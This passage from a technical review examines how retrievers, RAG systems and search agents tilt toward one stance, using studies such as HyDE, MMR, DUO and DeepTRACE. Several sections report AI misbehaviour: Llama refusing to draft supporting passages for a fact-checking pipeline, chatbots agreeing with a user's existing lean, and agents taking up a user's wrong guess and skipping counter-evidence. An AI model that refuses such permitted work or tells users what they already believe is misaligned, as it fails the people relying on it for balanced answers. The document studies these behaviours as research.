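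An opinion could get through that filter. Suppose the question is "Is nuclear energy good?" and the model writes eight passages, six in favor and two against. If each passage has a stance component of +s when in favor and −s when against, the average has a component of (6 − 2)s / 8, or s/2. The search then leans toward documents that favor nuclear energy, even though the question was neutral, and the searcher doesn't see the generated passages that caused this.

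The passages also depend on what the model already knows. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested HyDE and a similar method on three fact-checking benchmarks. The two methods improved performance consistently only when the made-up passages contained sentences that followed from the correct evidence. The retrievers that Avigad and colleagues tested favored the answer they predicted, and HyDE makes such a prediction part of the query.

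### Writing passages for and against a claim

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) slanted the made-up passages on purpose. They used a fact-checking system called HerO, in which the language model Llama 3.1 writes eight passages about a claim. BM25 and an embedding model use these passages to find evidence, and Llama then judges the claim. The researchers ran HerO on 500 claims and instructed Llama to write supporting, refuting or balanced passages.

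Bakke and Heggelund compared the evidence using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of documents two lists share by the number of distinct documents in the two lists combined. The similarity was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. They describe about half of the evidence as unique to each perspective. But if two lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.42 means the lists share about 59% of their documents (2 × 0.42 / 1.42), so about 41% of each list is unique.

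The verdicts changed much less. Supporting passages raised the share of claims the system judged true from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share it judged false by the same amount. With refuting or balanced passages, no category changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. These are net changes, so individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Llama's answers did depend on the evidence. Without any, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 claims, compared with 12 when it used the standard system. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the lists may have shared the most important evidence or that different documents said much the same thing. They did not label the stance of the evidence, so it is unclear whether supporting passages retrieved more supporting evidence. They also did not compare two runs with the same instruction, which would have shown how much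 the evidence varies by chance.

Llama refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused to write a refuting passage for only two claims. A system that searches separately for each side could therefore be worse at finding support for sensitive claims. This may be harmless when the claim is false, but the imbalance comes from the model's training rather than the documents.

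### Removing the slant from a query

Rewriting can also remove the searcher's opinion from the query. If a system rewrites both "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad" as "effects of nuclear energy", the two query vectors become identical, so q₊ − q₋ is zero and the own-stance effect disappears in any retriever. A fixed preference could remain, because the new query may still match one side's documents better.

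Neutral wording can lead to worse answers for people whose assumptions are correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) varied the wording of health questions put to language models. The models agreed with the established answer most often when the question assumed that answer, less often when the question was neutral, and least often when it assumed the opposite.

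Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested whether five query-rewriting methods reduce the biases of six retrievers. They measured the preferences for brevity, early answers, literal matches and repetition that Fayyaz and colleagues had identified. None of these is a preference for a particular stance, but literal matching can favor one side when the two sides use different words.

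The simplest method had a language model rephrase the query. The others were HyDE, Query2Doc (which adds a made-up passage to the original query instead of replacing it) and a version of each with extra training. For each bias, the team compared the scores of documents with and without the favored feature and computed

t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

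where n is the number of document pairs. The table shows the average size of t across all the biases and retrievers.

| Method | Average size of t | Reduction | Significant biases (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 8.72 | – | 21 |
| Simple rewriting | 4.02 | 54% | 13 |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20% | 20 |
| HyDE with extra training | 6.78 | 22% | 19 |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 29% | 16 |
| Query2Doc with extra training | 6.07 | 30% | 17 |

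Simple rewriting seems to be the best method, but t also falls when the scores become noisier. With an average difference of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 200 pairs, t is 7.1. Doubling the standard deviation halves t, even though the retriever still favors the same documents by the same amount on average.

Goyal and colleagues think this is much of what happened. After simple rewriting, the correlation between a document's score and the answer's position more than quadrupled from 0.11, and the correlation with repetition more than doubled. A study of rewriting and stance should therefore report the size of the own-stance effect as well as its statistical significance.

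Simple rewriting also did little on Fayyaz and colleagues' combined test, which combines the biases against the document with the answer. With the original queries, RetroMAE, Contriever and CoCoDR chose that document in 0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of cases. Simple rewriting improved only CoCoDR's rate, to 3.6%. HyDE raised the three rates to 2.8%, 4.0% and 20.0%.

The best result was 26.0%, for CoCoDR and HyDE with extra training. But that training used the original document behind each test pair, which a real search system would not have before finding it.

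### Searching for several perspectives

A system can run several slanted queries instead of making one query neutral. In the method that Chen and Choi tested, GPT-4 generates several perspectives on a question without access to the benchmark's own perspectives. The retriever searches for each perspective separately. The system takes the top document from each list, then the second from each, and so on, skipping duplicates until it has enough. Leung and Urminsky's search engine similarly alternated results from two queries.

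The perspectives can be questions as well as statements. *DIVERGE* (2026) gives a language model an answer written from one viewpoint, has it write a question that the answer would fit, and uses that question as the query.

This approach depends on the own-stance preference, because it needs a query that states the opposing view to retrieve more opposing documents. It also depends on the language model identifying the existing views, because the system does not search for any view the model leaves out.

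### Penalizing similar results

Another approach is to run one search and pick a varied set from the results. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced maximal marginal relevance (MMR) to reduce repetition while keeping results relevant. It builds the list one document at a time, choosing whichever remaining document d has the highest

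MMR(d) = λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here q is the query, and the maximum is over the documents s already on the list, so only the one most similar to the candidate counts. When λ is 1, documents are ranked only by their similarity to the query. Lower values penalize repetition more.

Suppose someone asks "Is nuclear energy good?" and the system must choose three of these five articles, with λ set to 0.5. The similarity scores are invented.

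| Article | Similarity to query | Similarity to A | MMR after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: For, because it emits little carbon | 0.90 | – | – |
| B: For, the same argument reworded | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| C: Against, disputing A's argument | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.020 |
| D: For, because it reduces gas imports | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| E: For, because it creates jobs | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.080 |

Article A comes first because it is closest to the query, and D comes second with a score of 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10. If none of the remaining articles is closer to D than to A, their scores stay the same and E comes third. Ordinary ranking would have returned A, B and C. MMR removed the repetition but also the only article against nuclear energy.

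A milder penalty does not solve the problem. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a fact-checking system that uses MMR with λ = 0.75 to pick 10 sources from 40. With that setting, the list in this example would be A, D and B.

Dissimilar documents don't necessarily disagree, because people can support the same conclusion for unrelated reasons. Good rebuttals are often very similar to the arguments they answer. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of MMR in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. MMR works better when the opposing article raises a different subject, such as nuclear waste.

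### How much these methods help

Chen and Choi tested both methods on their benchmark, BERDS. For MMR, they chose from the top 100 results. The table shows how often the top five documents covered every perspective on a question.

| Collection and retriever | Original ranking | MMR | Several queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.64% | 33.55% | 33.74% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.74% | 25.38% | 26.24% |
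| Sphere, DPR | 3.86% | 2.60% | 2.01% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.37% | 15.54% | 14.84% |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.20% | 8.03% | 10.39% |
| Wikipedia, DPR | 6.21% | 6.06% | 6.65% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.44% | 26.56% | 24.83% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.59% | 21.18% | 24.96% |

With Contriever and the Sphere web collection, each method covered all the perspectives for about three more questions in every hundred. Coverage was still far below the 89.18% reached by pooling the top 100 results from several retrievers.

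Separate queries may have helped so little because many results contained neither side. Only 55% of the documents Contriever found on Sphere this way contained any of the benchmark's perspectives. Suppose three results come from a search for one side and two from a search for the other, and each has a 30% chance of containing the side searched for. The chance of covering both sides is then (1 − 0.7³) × (1 − 0.7²), or about 34%.

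### Choosing results by stance

A system can also measure differences of opinion directly. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) keeps the MMR procedure but replaces text similarity with a measure of how differently two articles frame an issue.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets a quota instead. A small language model labels the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system keeps the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If one kind is missing, the system searches as far down as rank 50. If it still can't meet the quota, it fills the remaining places by rank.

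The team tested this on 210 contested questions after adding one-sided articles to the collection. Another language model then answered each question using five documents. The table shows the average stance of the answers, from −1 (every answer opposed the claim) to 1 (every answer supported it).

| How the system chose five documents | Supporting articles added | Opposing articles added |
|---|---|---|
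| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |

When the team added opposing articles, MMR included slightly fewer of them than the quota did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), yet its answers leaned further from zero. The number of added articles matters less if the list also includes the other side. But the quota was clearly better than MMR only for this collection, and it chose from 50 documents while MMR chose from 20. An average near zero could also come from equal numbers of one-sided answers in each direction.

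The quota depends on accurate labels. The classifier labeled 90.5% of the added articles correctly, but for 23% to 30% of the questions, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label.

### Finding the axis of a debate

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, measure balance without labeling each document. Their method is called Perspective-Aligned Information Retrieval, or PAIR:

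1. GPT-3.5 writes eight articles on a question, four for each side.
2. An encoder turns the articles into vectors.
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these vectors vary most. Because the articles share a topic and differ mainly in the side they take, this direction should run from one side of the debate to the other.
4. The position of each search result's vector along this axis gives it a score.

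Their measure of bias, Discounted Uniformity of Perspectives (DUO), is based on how much these scores vary near the top of the list:

balance = Σᵢ Vᵢ / log₂ i

Vᵢ is the variance of the first i scores, and the sum starts at i = 2 because one document has no variance. Dividing by the logarithm gives more weight to the top of the list. The result is then compared with the best and worst possible orders of the same documents:

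DUO = 1 − (balance − worst) / (best − worst)

A DUO of 0 means the order is as balanced as possible, and a DUO of 1 means it is as unbalanced as possible. Suppose three articles for nuclear energy each score +1 and three against it each score −1.

| Order | Balance | DUO |
|---|---|---|
| For, for, for, against, against, against | 1.18 | 1 |
| For, for, against, for, against, against | 1.74 | 0.67 |
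| For, against, for, against, for, against | 2.86 | 0 |

These figures measure variance around the average of the first i scores, as the paper's description implies. The paper's printed formula instead uses the average of the whole list, which would give all three orders the same balance.

DUO measures only the order of the results, so a list with nine articles for nuclear energy and one against it can still have a DUO of 0 if the opposing article is near the top. Reranking by DUO can move a low-ranked perspective up, but it can't add one that is missing from the list.

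With the best of 124 encoders, sentence-T5-XL, the axis put 95.3% of GPT-3.5's articles on the correct side. The average across all 124 was 85.5%. The axis does not show which end corresponds to which side, so the team used whichever assignment fit better. With eight articles, random guessing would score about 64% under this rule.

Real articles may be harder to separate, because they are less one-sided and differ in many other ways. The same encoder, Sentence-T5-XL, could not identify the matching opinion in Blair and colleagues' rewritten statements, where the opposing statement had the more similar wording.

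Ziems and colleagues then tested whether DUO predicts changes in people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to 3, used a page of up to ten search results, and rated it again. The team randomly gave each person the most or least balanced order according to DUO. It then estimated

final opinion = β₀ + β₁ × initial opinion + β₂ × signed DUO

where the sign shows which side the order favored. For real web pages, β₂ was 0.14 across all 225 trials, which was not statistically significant. In the 99 trials where people opened at least one result, it was 0.39 (p = 0.036). By that estimate, changing from a balanced order to the most biased one would shift opinion by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

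This modestly supports DUO. People decided whether to click after seeing the results, so those who clicked on a biased page may have differed from those who clicked on a balanced one. The effect may also plausibly exist only for people who read the articles.

A reranker based on DUO would search for the order with the lowest score while keeping the results relevant. Ziems and colleagues leave this to future work, partly because finding the best and worst orders takes a lot of computation.

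### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space can make a false claim look credible. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or consensus clearly favors one. It traces the problem to journalists applying a rule meant for opinions to facts they could check. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people's reasons for disliking AI answers included both one-sidedness and false balance.

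Under the quota method, for example, if 48 of the top 50 documents reject the claim that 5G causes COVID-19 and two support it, the system goes down the list until it finds those two. It then returns five documents, two that support the claim and three that reject it, which makes the sides look almost even. Ziems and colleagues warn that balancing some topics could spread misinformation or hate, and they urge developers to choose topics carefully.

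Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between questions of fact and questions of opinion. More evidence about a fact should bring the answer closer to a single truth, while more evidence about opinions should show more clearly how people disagree. But many queries mix the two. For example, whether nuclear energy is good depends on facts about accidents and costs, and on how much someone values cheap electricity or low emissions.

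For opinions, a system can give each view space in proportion to how common it is. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, do this for reviews and forum posts, using a language model to place each document on a seven-point scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). The system then chooses documents to minimize the Wasserstein-1 distance between the list and a target distribution:

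W₁ = Σᵢ |F(i) − G(i)| × 10

F(i) and G(i) are the shares of the list and of the target at or below point i, and 10 is the gap between points. If 60% of a hotel's reviews are at +20 and 40% are at −20, a list with nine positive reviews and one negative has a distance of 0.3 × 40 = 12. The distance grows as the opinions get further apart, so confusing praise with complaints increases it more than confusing strong praise with mild praise.

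On each of three collections, the version suited to it reduced this distance by 43% to 80% compared with ordinary retrieval. The benefit to readers is less certain. With five documents, a panel of language models rated the answers from one version better in 51 comparisons and those from ordinary retrieval better in 8, with no clear preference in the other 97.

The share of pages that support a claim does not show whether the claim is true. Suppose 100 web pages discuss a medical claim and 30 support it, but all 30 repeat one discredited study. The table shows how three rules would fill a list of ten results.

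| Rule | Supporting pages | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 5 | Which side each page takes, and whether the question is open enough to deserve balance |
| Exposure in proportion to opinion | 3 | Which side each page takes, and how common each view is |
| Exposure in proportion to evidence | 0 or 1 | Which side each page takes, how strong its evidence is, and whether pages share a source |

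WARP estimates how common a view is by counting documents, unless developers supply another target such as a survey. Counting documents gives more weight to people who publish more.

Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence suits factual questions best, but the system must first work out much of the answer. If its estimate is wrong, the list will hide the documents that could correct it. A view with 4% of the evidence would also get only 0.4 places in a list of ten, so rounding might remove it entirely.

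## How slanted retrieval affects a language model's answer

A person who gets a one-sided list of results can scroll down or open the one article that disagrees. In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a language model reads the list and writes a single answer from it. If someone asks "Is nuclear energy good?", the answer may be favorable because most articles in the corpus support nuclear energy, because the retriever ranks supporting articles higher, or because the model leans that way even without documents. These leanings can add up or cancel out, so the slant of the list does not by itself determine the slant of the answer.

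### Using the retriever to offset the model

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, used one scale to measure bias in the corpus, the retriever, the model and the whole system. The scale works like Tang and colleagues' measure of lean, running from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative) for politics and from −1 (only men) to +1 (only women) for gender. They scored the retriever on the top document for each question, the model on its answers without documents, and the system on its answers with that document. The retriever's score includes any slant in the corpus.

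The 145 gender questions asked for a name, such as that of a famous athlete. In the 200 political questions, the model chose between a liberal and a conservative statement, for example on how gun control affects public safety. None of the questions was worded to favor a side, so the study concerns fixed preferences rather than agreement with the user.

The team fine-tuned GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million parameters, to favor conservative documents for one task and documents about women for the other. By varying the length and extent of the training, and by blending the tuned model with the original, they produced 60 versions for each task. They connected 20 of these to each of six language models. The system's bias rose in a roughly straight line with the retriever's:

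R = s × E + L + ε

R is the system's bias, E is the retriever's bias, L is the language model's bias when it answers without documents, and ε covers everything else. The sensitivity s is how much the bias of the answers changes when the retriever's bias changes.

The table shows the political results. The last column is a rough estimate from two points on each line, one for the original retriever (bias −0.43) and one for the retriever that would bring the system's bias to zero.

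| Language model | Bias without documents | Bias with the original retriever | Retriever bias needed for a balanced system | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
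| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.54 |

Llama 405B chose mostly liberal answers on its own, but a retriever with almost no political bias was enough to balance its answers. On the gender questions, all six models needed a retriever that favored women, with a bias between +0.32 and +0.38. Kim and colleagues conclude that a small retriever can overcome the bias of a model thousands of times its size if the model is sensitive enough to the documents.

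Model size may matter less here than how closely a model follows its documents. The political prompt included an instruction to answer based on the document, and Llama 405B did so more consistently than the smaller models. The formula also suggests that a model's own bias carries over in full, which would require a retriever bias of about +0.81 for Llama 405B instead of +0.04. The difference of about 0.77 would have to go into ε, making ε nearly as large as the model's own bias. The document therefore seems to replace most of the model's bias instead of adding to it.

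### Why a neutral retriever may not be enough

If developers adjusted the retriever to have zero political bias, the estimates above imply that the system with Llama 8B would still have a bias of about −0.24, and the one with Mistral about −0.29. To balance Llama 8B's answers, the retriever would have to return a conservative document for 70% of questions and a liberal one for 30%. Anyone auditing that retriever alone would find it heavily biased, even though the system's answers were balanced.

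This approach needs a different correction for each language model, so replacing the model could bring the bias back. Kim and colleagues could not balance Qwen 2 7B on politics at all, because it had a strong bias and its answers barely changed with the documents. The political labels are also uncertain. In a check on 100 documents, the labeling model agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, though the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time. Search quality mostly stayed close to the original. The score for the top result was 0.526 for the original retriever and between 0.481 and 0.526 for the versions that balanced the political answers.

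This kind of correction cannot remove an own-stance preference. If a retriever's results lean +0.2 for one query and −0.2 for the opposite query, shifting both by 0.3 gives +0.5 and +0.1. The gap is still 0.4, and the answers from a model with a sensitivity of 0.6 would differ by 0.24.

The gaps that Tang and colleagues measured were much smaller, at most 0.045 for paired queries. Even with a sensitivity of 1, a gap of 0.045 would change the answers by 0.045, far less than the −0.47 measured for Llama 405B with the original retriever. The comparison is rough because Tang and colleagues examined ten results and Kim and colleagues only one, but it suggests that fixed preferences in the model and the corpus could matter more for many political questions than the retriever's preference for agreement.

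### When the documents disagree

Most RAG systems pass the model several documents, which may conflict. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how eight models, all now old, handle such conflicts. They asked each model a factual question without documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer, and asked the model the question again with one or both kinds of passage.

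When GPT-4 was given only passages opposing its original answer, it kept that answer in 8.9% of the cases where it chose either the original or the opposing answer. With one supporting and one opposing passage, it kept its answer in 65.4% of such cases. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, but a model that weighed the two passages equally would keep its answer half the time, so most of the models had only a weak bias on these questions. ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time, which means it favored the opposing passage.

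The number and order of the passages often mattered more. ChatGPT kept its answer 30% of the time when one passage out of three supported it and 86% of the time when two did. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. A retriever that returns more documents on one side could therefore change the answers of most of these models. GPT-4 changed its answer less often, keeping it half the time even when only one passage out of three supported it.

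In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked for features that make a model's answer more likely to agree with one document than with a conflicting one. They collected web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and gave models one paragraph supporting a yes answer and one supporting a no answer. A paragraph's win rate was how often the model's answer agreed with it when it was paired with different opposing paragraphs.

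Paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's tended to win more often for every model except GPT-4. Adding a line saying the text was about the question also raised a paragraph's win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered it. The models seem to have used relevance as a substitute for quality, which would favor pages that repeat the question's wording.

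### Repetition and the source of a claim

Newer models do respond to who makes a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The tests used fictional people, places and organizations, so the models could not rely on memory. Each test contained two tables, each attributed to a fictional source, that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth.

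To measure the effect of the source, the team calculated

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

and averaged this over thousands of conflicts, presenting the tables in both orders. The models tended to trust government agencies most, followed by newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. But repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

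Retrieving several rewordings of one argument can also slant a model's answer. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which paraphrases of one argument outweighed documents that offered distinct support. It also cites a study in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to make answers more correct, while diverse documents helped a lot. If a retriever returns five rewordings of one argument for nuclear energy and two separate arguments against it, the model may treat the case for nuclear energy as having far more evidence than it does.

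Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that reasoning raised accuracy on health claims by 2% to 11%, but models still agreed more often when the question assumed the claim more strongly. Models can also notice contrary evidence without acting on it. In a logic test, *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that weakened an earlier conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognized this 95.4% of the time but revised its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time.

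### Checking claims against unreliable sources

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CONFACT to test how well models judge factual claims when reliable and unreliable sources conflict. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results for each question. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting documents for 611 of the claims.

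Because 486 of these claims are false, a system that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" and so penalizes a system that ignores the rarer answer. When models answered from each passage separately and the majority answer was used, the result was almost always "no", so accuracy was about 80% but macro F1 was only about 46 out of 100.

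Ge and colleagues then used information about each publisher's reliability to filter or rerank the documents, or included it as text in the model's input. The table shows the best macro F1 for each model on all 611 claims.

| Model | Best score without source information | Best score with source information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 2 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Mistral | 71.5 | 73.9 |

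All three best scores came from giving the model the source information when it wrote the answer. But the gains are small, and the paper's claim of a ten-point improvement for Llama 3.1 does not match these figures. Adding a reliability score to the ranking usually made results worse. The researchers suggest that a reputable publisher's page may not contain the most useful evidence, and that removing unreliable pages can take away context a model needs to recognize misinformation.

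A small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026) also found little benefit from having a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, assess the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers. Its score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19. People find these conflicts difficult too. Four researchers who judged a sample of CONFACT claims were right only about half the time, with or without source information, and often answered "unsure".

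### Counting the same match twice

A document that agrees with the query could benefit at two stages. The retriever might rank it higher because it resembles the query, and the model might then give it more weight for the same reason. Lewis and colleagues' formula for RAG uses the retriever's score at both stages, to select documents and to weight them.

In most current systems, the model receives the documents as text and any second effect depends on how it reads them. Suppose a share a of the retrieved documents agrees with the query, and the model gives each of them w times the weight of an opposing document. The agreeing side's share of the total weight is then

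agreeing share = a × w / (a × w + 1 − a)

In the invented nuclear energy collection, 64% of the top ten results agreed with the query. If w is 1.2, the agreeing side gets 68% of the weight. If only about 51% agreed, as Tang and colleagues' results imply, that side would get about 56%, compared with 55% for a balanced list. With a retriever preference that small, most of the slant would come from the reading stage.

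No published study appears to have directly tested whether the two effects combine this way. Wan and colleagues found that a model is more likely to adopt a document's answer when the document is similar to the question, but their questions were neutral, so similarity did not mean agreement. The closest test of the reading stage, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, kept the documents the same and changed only what the question assumed, so the differences it found in the models' answers cannot have come from retrieval.

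Those differences may also have come from the models' tendency to agree with the user, rather than from how they weighed the documents. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analyzed 10,022 conversations in which people discussed a decision with a chatbot. The chatbot's first reply was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise considerations favoring an option when the person was already leaning toward it.

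Researchers could separate these effects by retrieving one list for "nuclear energy is good" (D₊) and another for "nuclear energy is bad" (D₋), then pairing each list with each query. If A is the average stance of the answers, the total effect of reversing the query splits into two parts:

A(D₊, q₊) − A(D₋, q₋) = [A(D₊, q₊) − A(D₋, q₊)] + [A(D₋, q₊) − A(D₋, q₋)]

The first part is the effect of changing the documents, and the second is that of changing the query the model reads. Asking the model both queries without documents would show how much it agrees with the user without retrieval. If the documents' effect depended on which query the model read, that would be evidence that retrieval and reading reinforce each other.

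### Audits of AI answer engines

AI answer engines search the web and write answers with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them in August 2025, including deep research systems, which search in several rounds before writing a long report. Of the 303 test questions, 168 were about debates, and many of these assumed an answer. For example, one asked why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels.

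A language model split each answer into statements and labeled each one as for, against or neutral toward the view implied by the question. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Average statements per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 141.6 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 52.7 |
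| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 34.9 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 36.7 |

These figures do not measure how often the answers agreed with the question, because an answer counts as one-sided even if it entirely rejects the question's assumption or contains only neutral statements. This may partly explain Copilot's rate, since only 13.2% of its statements were relevant to the question. Longer answers also have more chances to include at least one statement on each side, which may help explain why GPT-5 deep research did best.

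Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 deep research was asked the supporting and the opposing version of a debate question and gave one-sided answers that agreed with each version. They did not label the stance of the cited sources, so it is unclear whether the searches returned one-sided evidence or the model selected it from a balanced set.

Findings about ordinary search engines may not apply to these systems. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the ordinary results with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above them. The sources in the two had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18, roughly equivalent to two lists of ten sharing three sources. On a separate set of sensitive queries, such as political ones, 33.4% of AI Overviews took a stance, compared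 with 5.6% of answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews changed more than ordinary results did when a query was slightly reworded, so it makes sense to test them with reversed questions.

Other studies have examined the slant of queries more directly. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Li and Sinnamon, which found that a query's sentiment influenced the answer's sentiment. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) had assistants answer users who either believed a claim or wanted to check it, but it examined the credibility of the cited sources, not their stance.

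The effect on users has been studied more. Leung and Urminsky found that ChatGPT's answers to opposite queries made people's beliefs diverge. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) cites an experiment in which conversational search led people to more one-sided information than ordinary search did, especially when the system reinforced their views.

None of these audits reversed the stance of a question and then measured the stance of the cited sources. Even such a test would not fully separate the effect of the search results from the effect of how the model uses them, because a model may cite only some of the sources it receives. In the *DeepTRACE* tests, YouChat's deep research system left 66.3% of its listed sources uncited. Auditors would need the full list of documents the model received to tell whether opposing articles were missing from the search results or were retrieved but not used.

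## How search agents gather one-sided evidence

Unlike the RAG systems in the previous section, which mostly search once, a search agent searches repeatedly, and what it finds affects what it does next. Suppose an agent suspects that nuclear energy is dangerous and searches for "nuclear accidents". It opens two of the ten results, both about the same type of reactor, and then searches for that reactor's safety record. The new results describe more failures. After a third search it has enough material for a report, so it stops. Every article it read may be accurate and relevant. It may never have rejected an article supporting nuclear energy, because its queries didn't return one.

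An agent can therefore narrow its own evidence at several points. Its hypothesis affects how it words the query, the ranking and snippets affect which documents it opens, and those documents affect the next query. If it stops once its sources seem to agree, a few one-sided early results can end the search before the agent finds anything that contradicts them.

### Testing a guess by looking for support

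In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" tends to try 8-10-12, hears that it fits, and becomes more confident. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1-2-3 would have shown that the guess was wrong, because it fits the rule too.

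In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a similar game with up to 45 tests per rule, counting a model twice if its step-by-step reasoning could be switched on or off. All of them proposed more numbers that fit their current guess than numbers that contradicted it, with 0.14 to 0.72 contradicting tests for each fitting one. Models with a higher ratio tended to discover more of the rules. Better reasoning did not raise the ratio, however. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

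The team also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to take a property of the last test and try the opposite. The second was to find two rules, the hidden one and its complement. The paper reports that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six models that reason before answering. The other five averaged 19% without either instruction, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

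Looking for support can still show that a guess is wrong. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, an example that fits the guess may break the rule and so refute the guess. Similarly, an agent that searches for evidence that a drug works may learn something from finding none. The strategy fails when supporting examples are easy to find whether or not the guess is right, as they often are on the web.

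### A wrong guess from the user

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer. They generated small collections of very short documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not rely on memory. One question asks who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents support the right author, three support a wrong one, and the rest are unrelated. The evidence favors the right author, because firsthand records from the time name that author and only later records name the other.

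The agent could make eight tool calls in total, using one tool that returned up to three search results and another that opened a document. In one condition, it received only the question. In the other, the user added that they believed the wrong author was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Each model did this for 200 collections. The table gives the effects of the wrong guess in percentage points.

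| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Drop in runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

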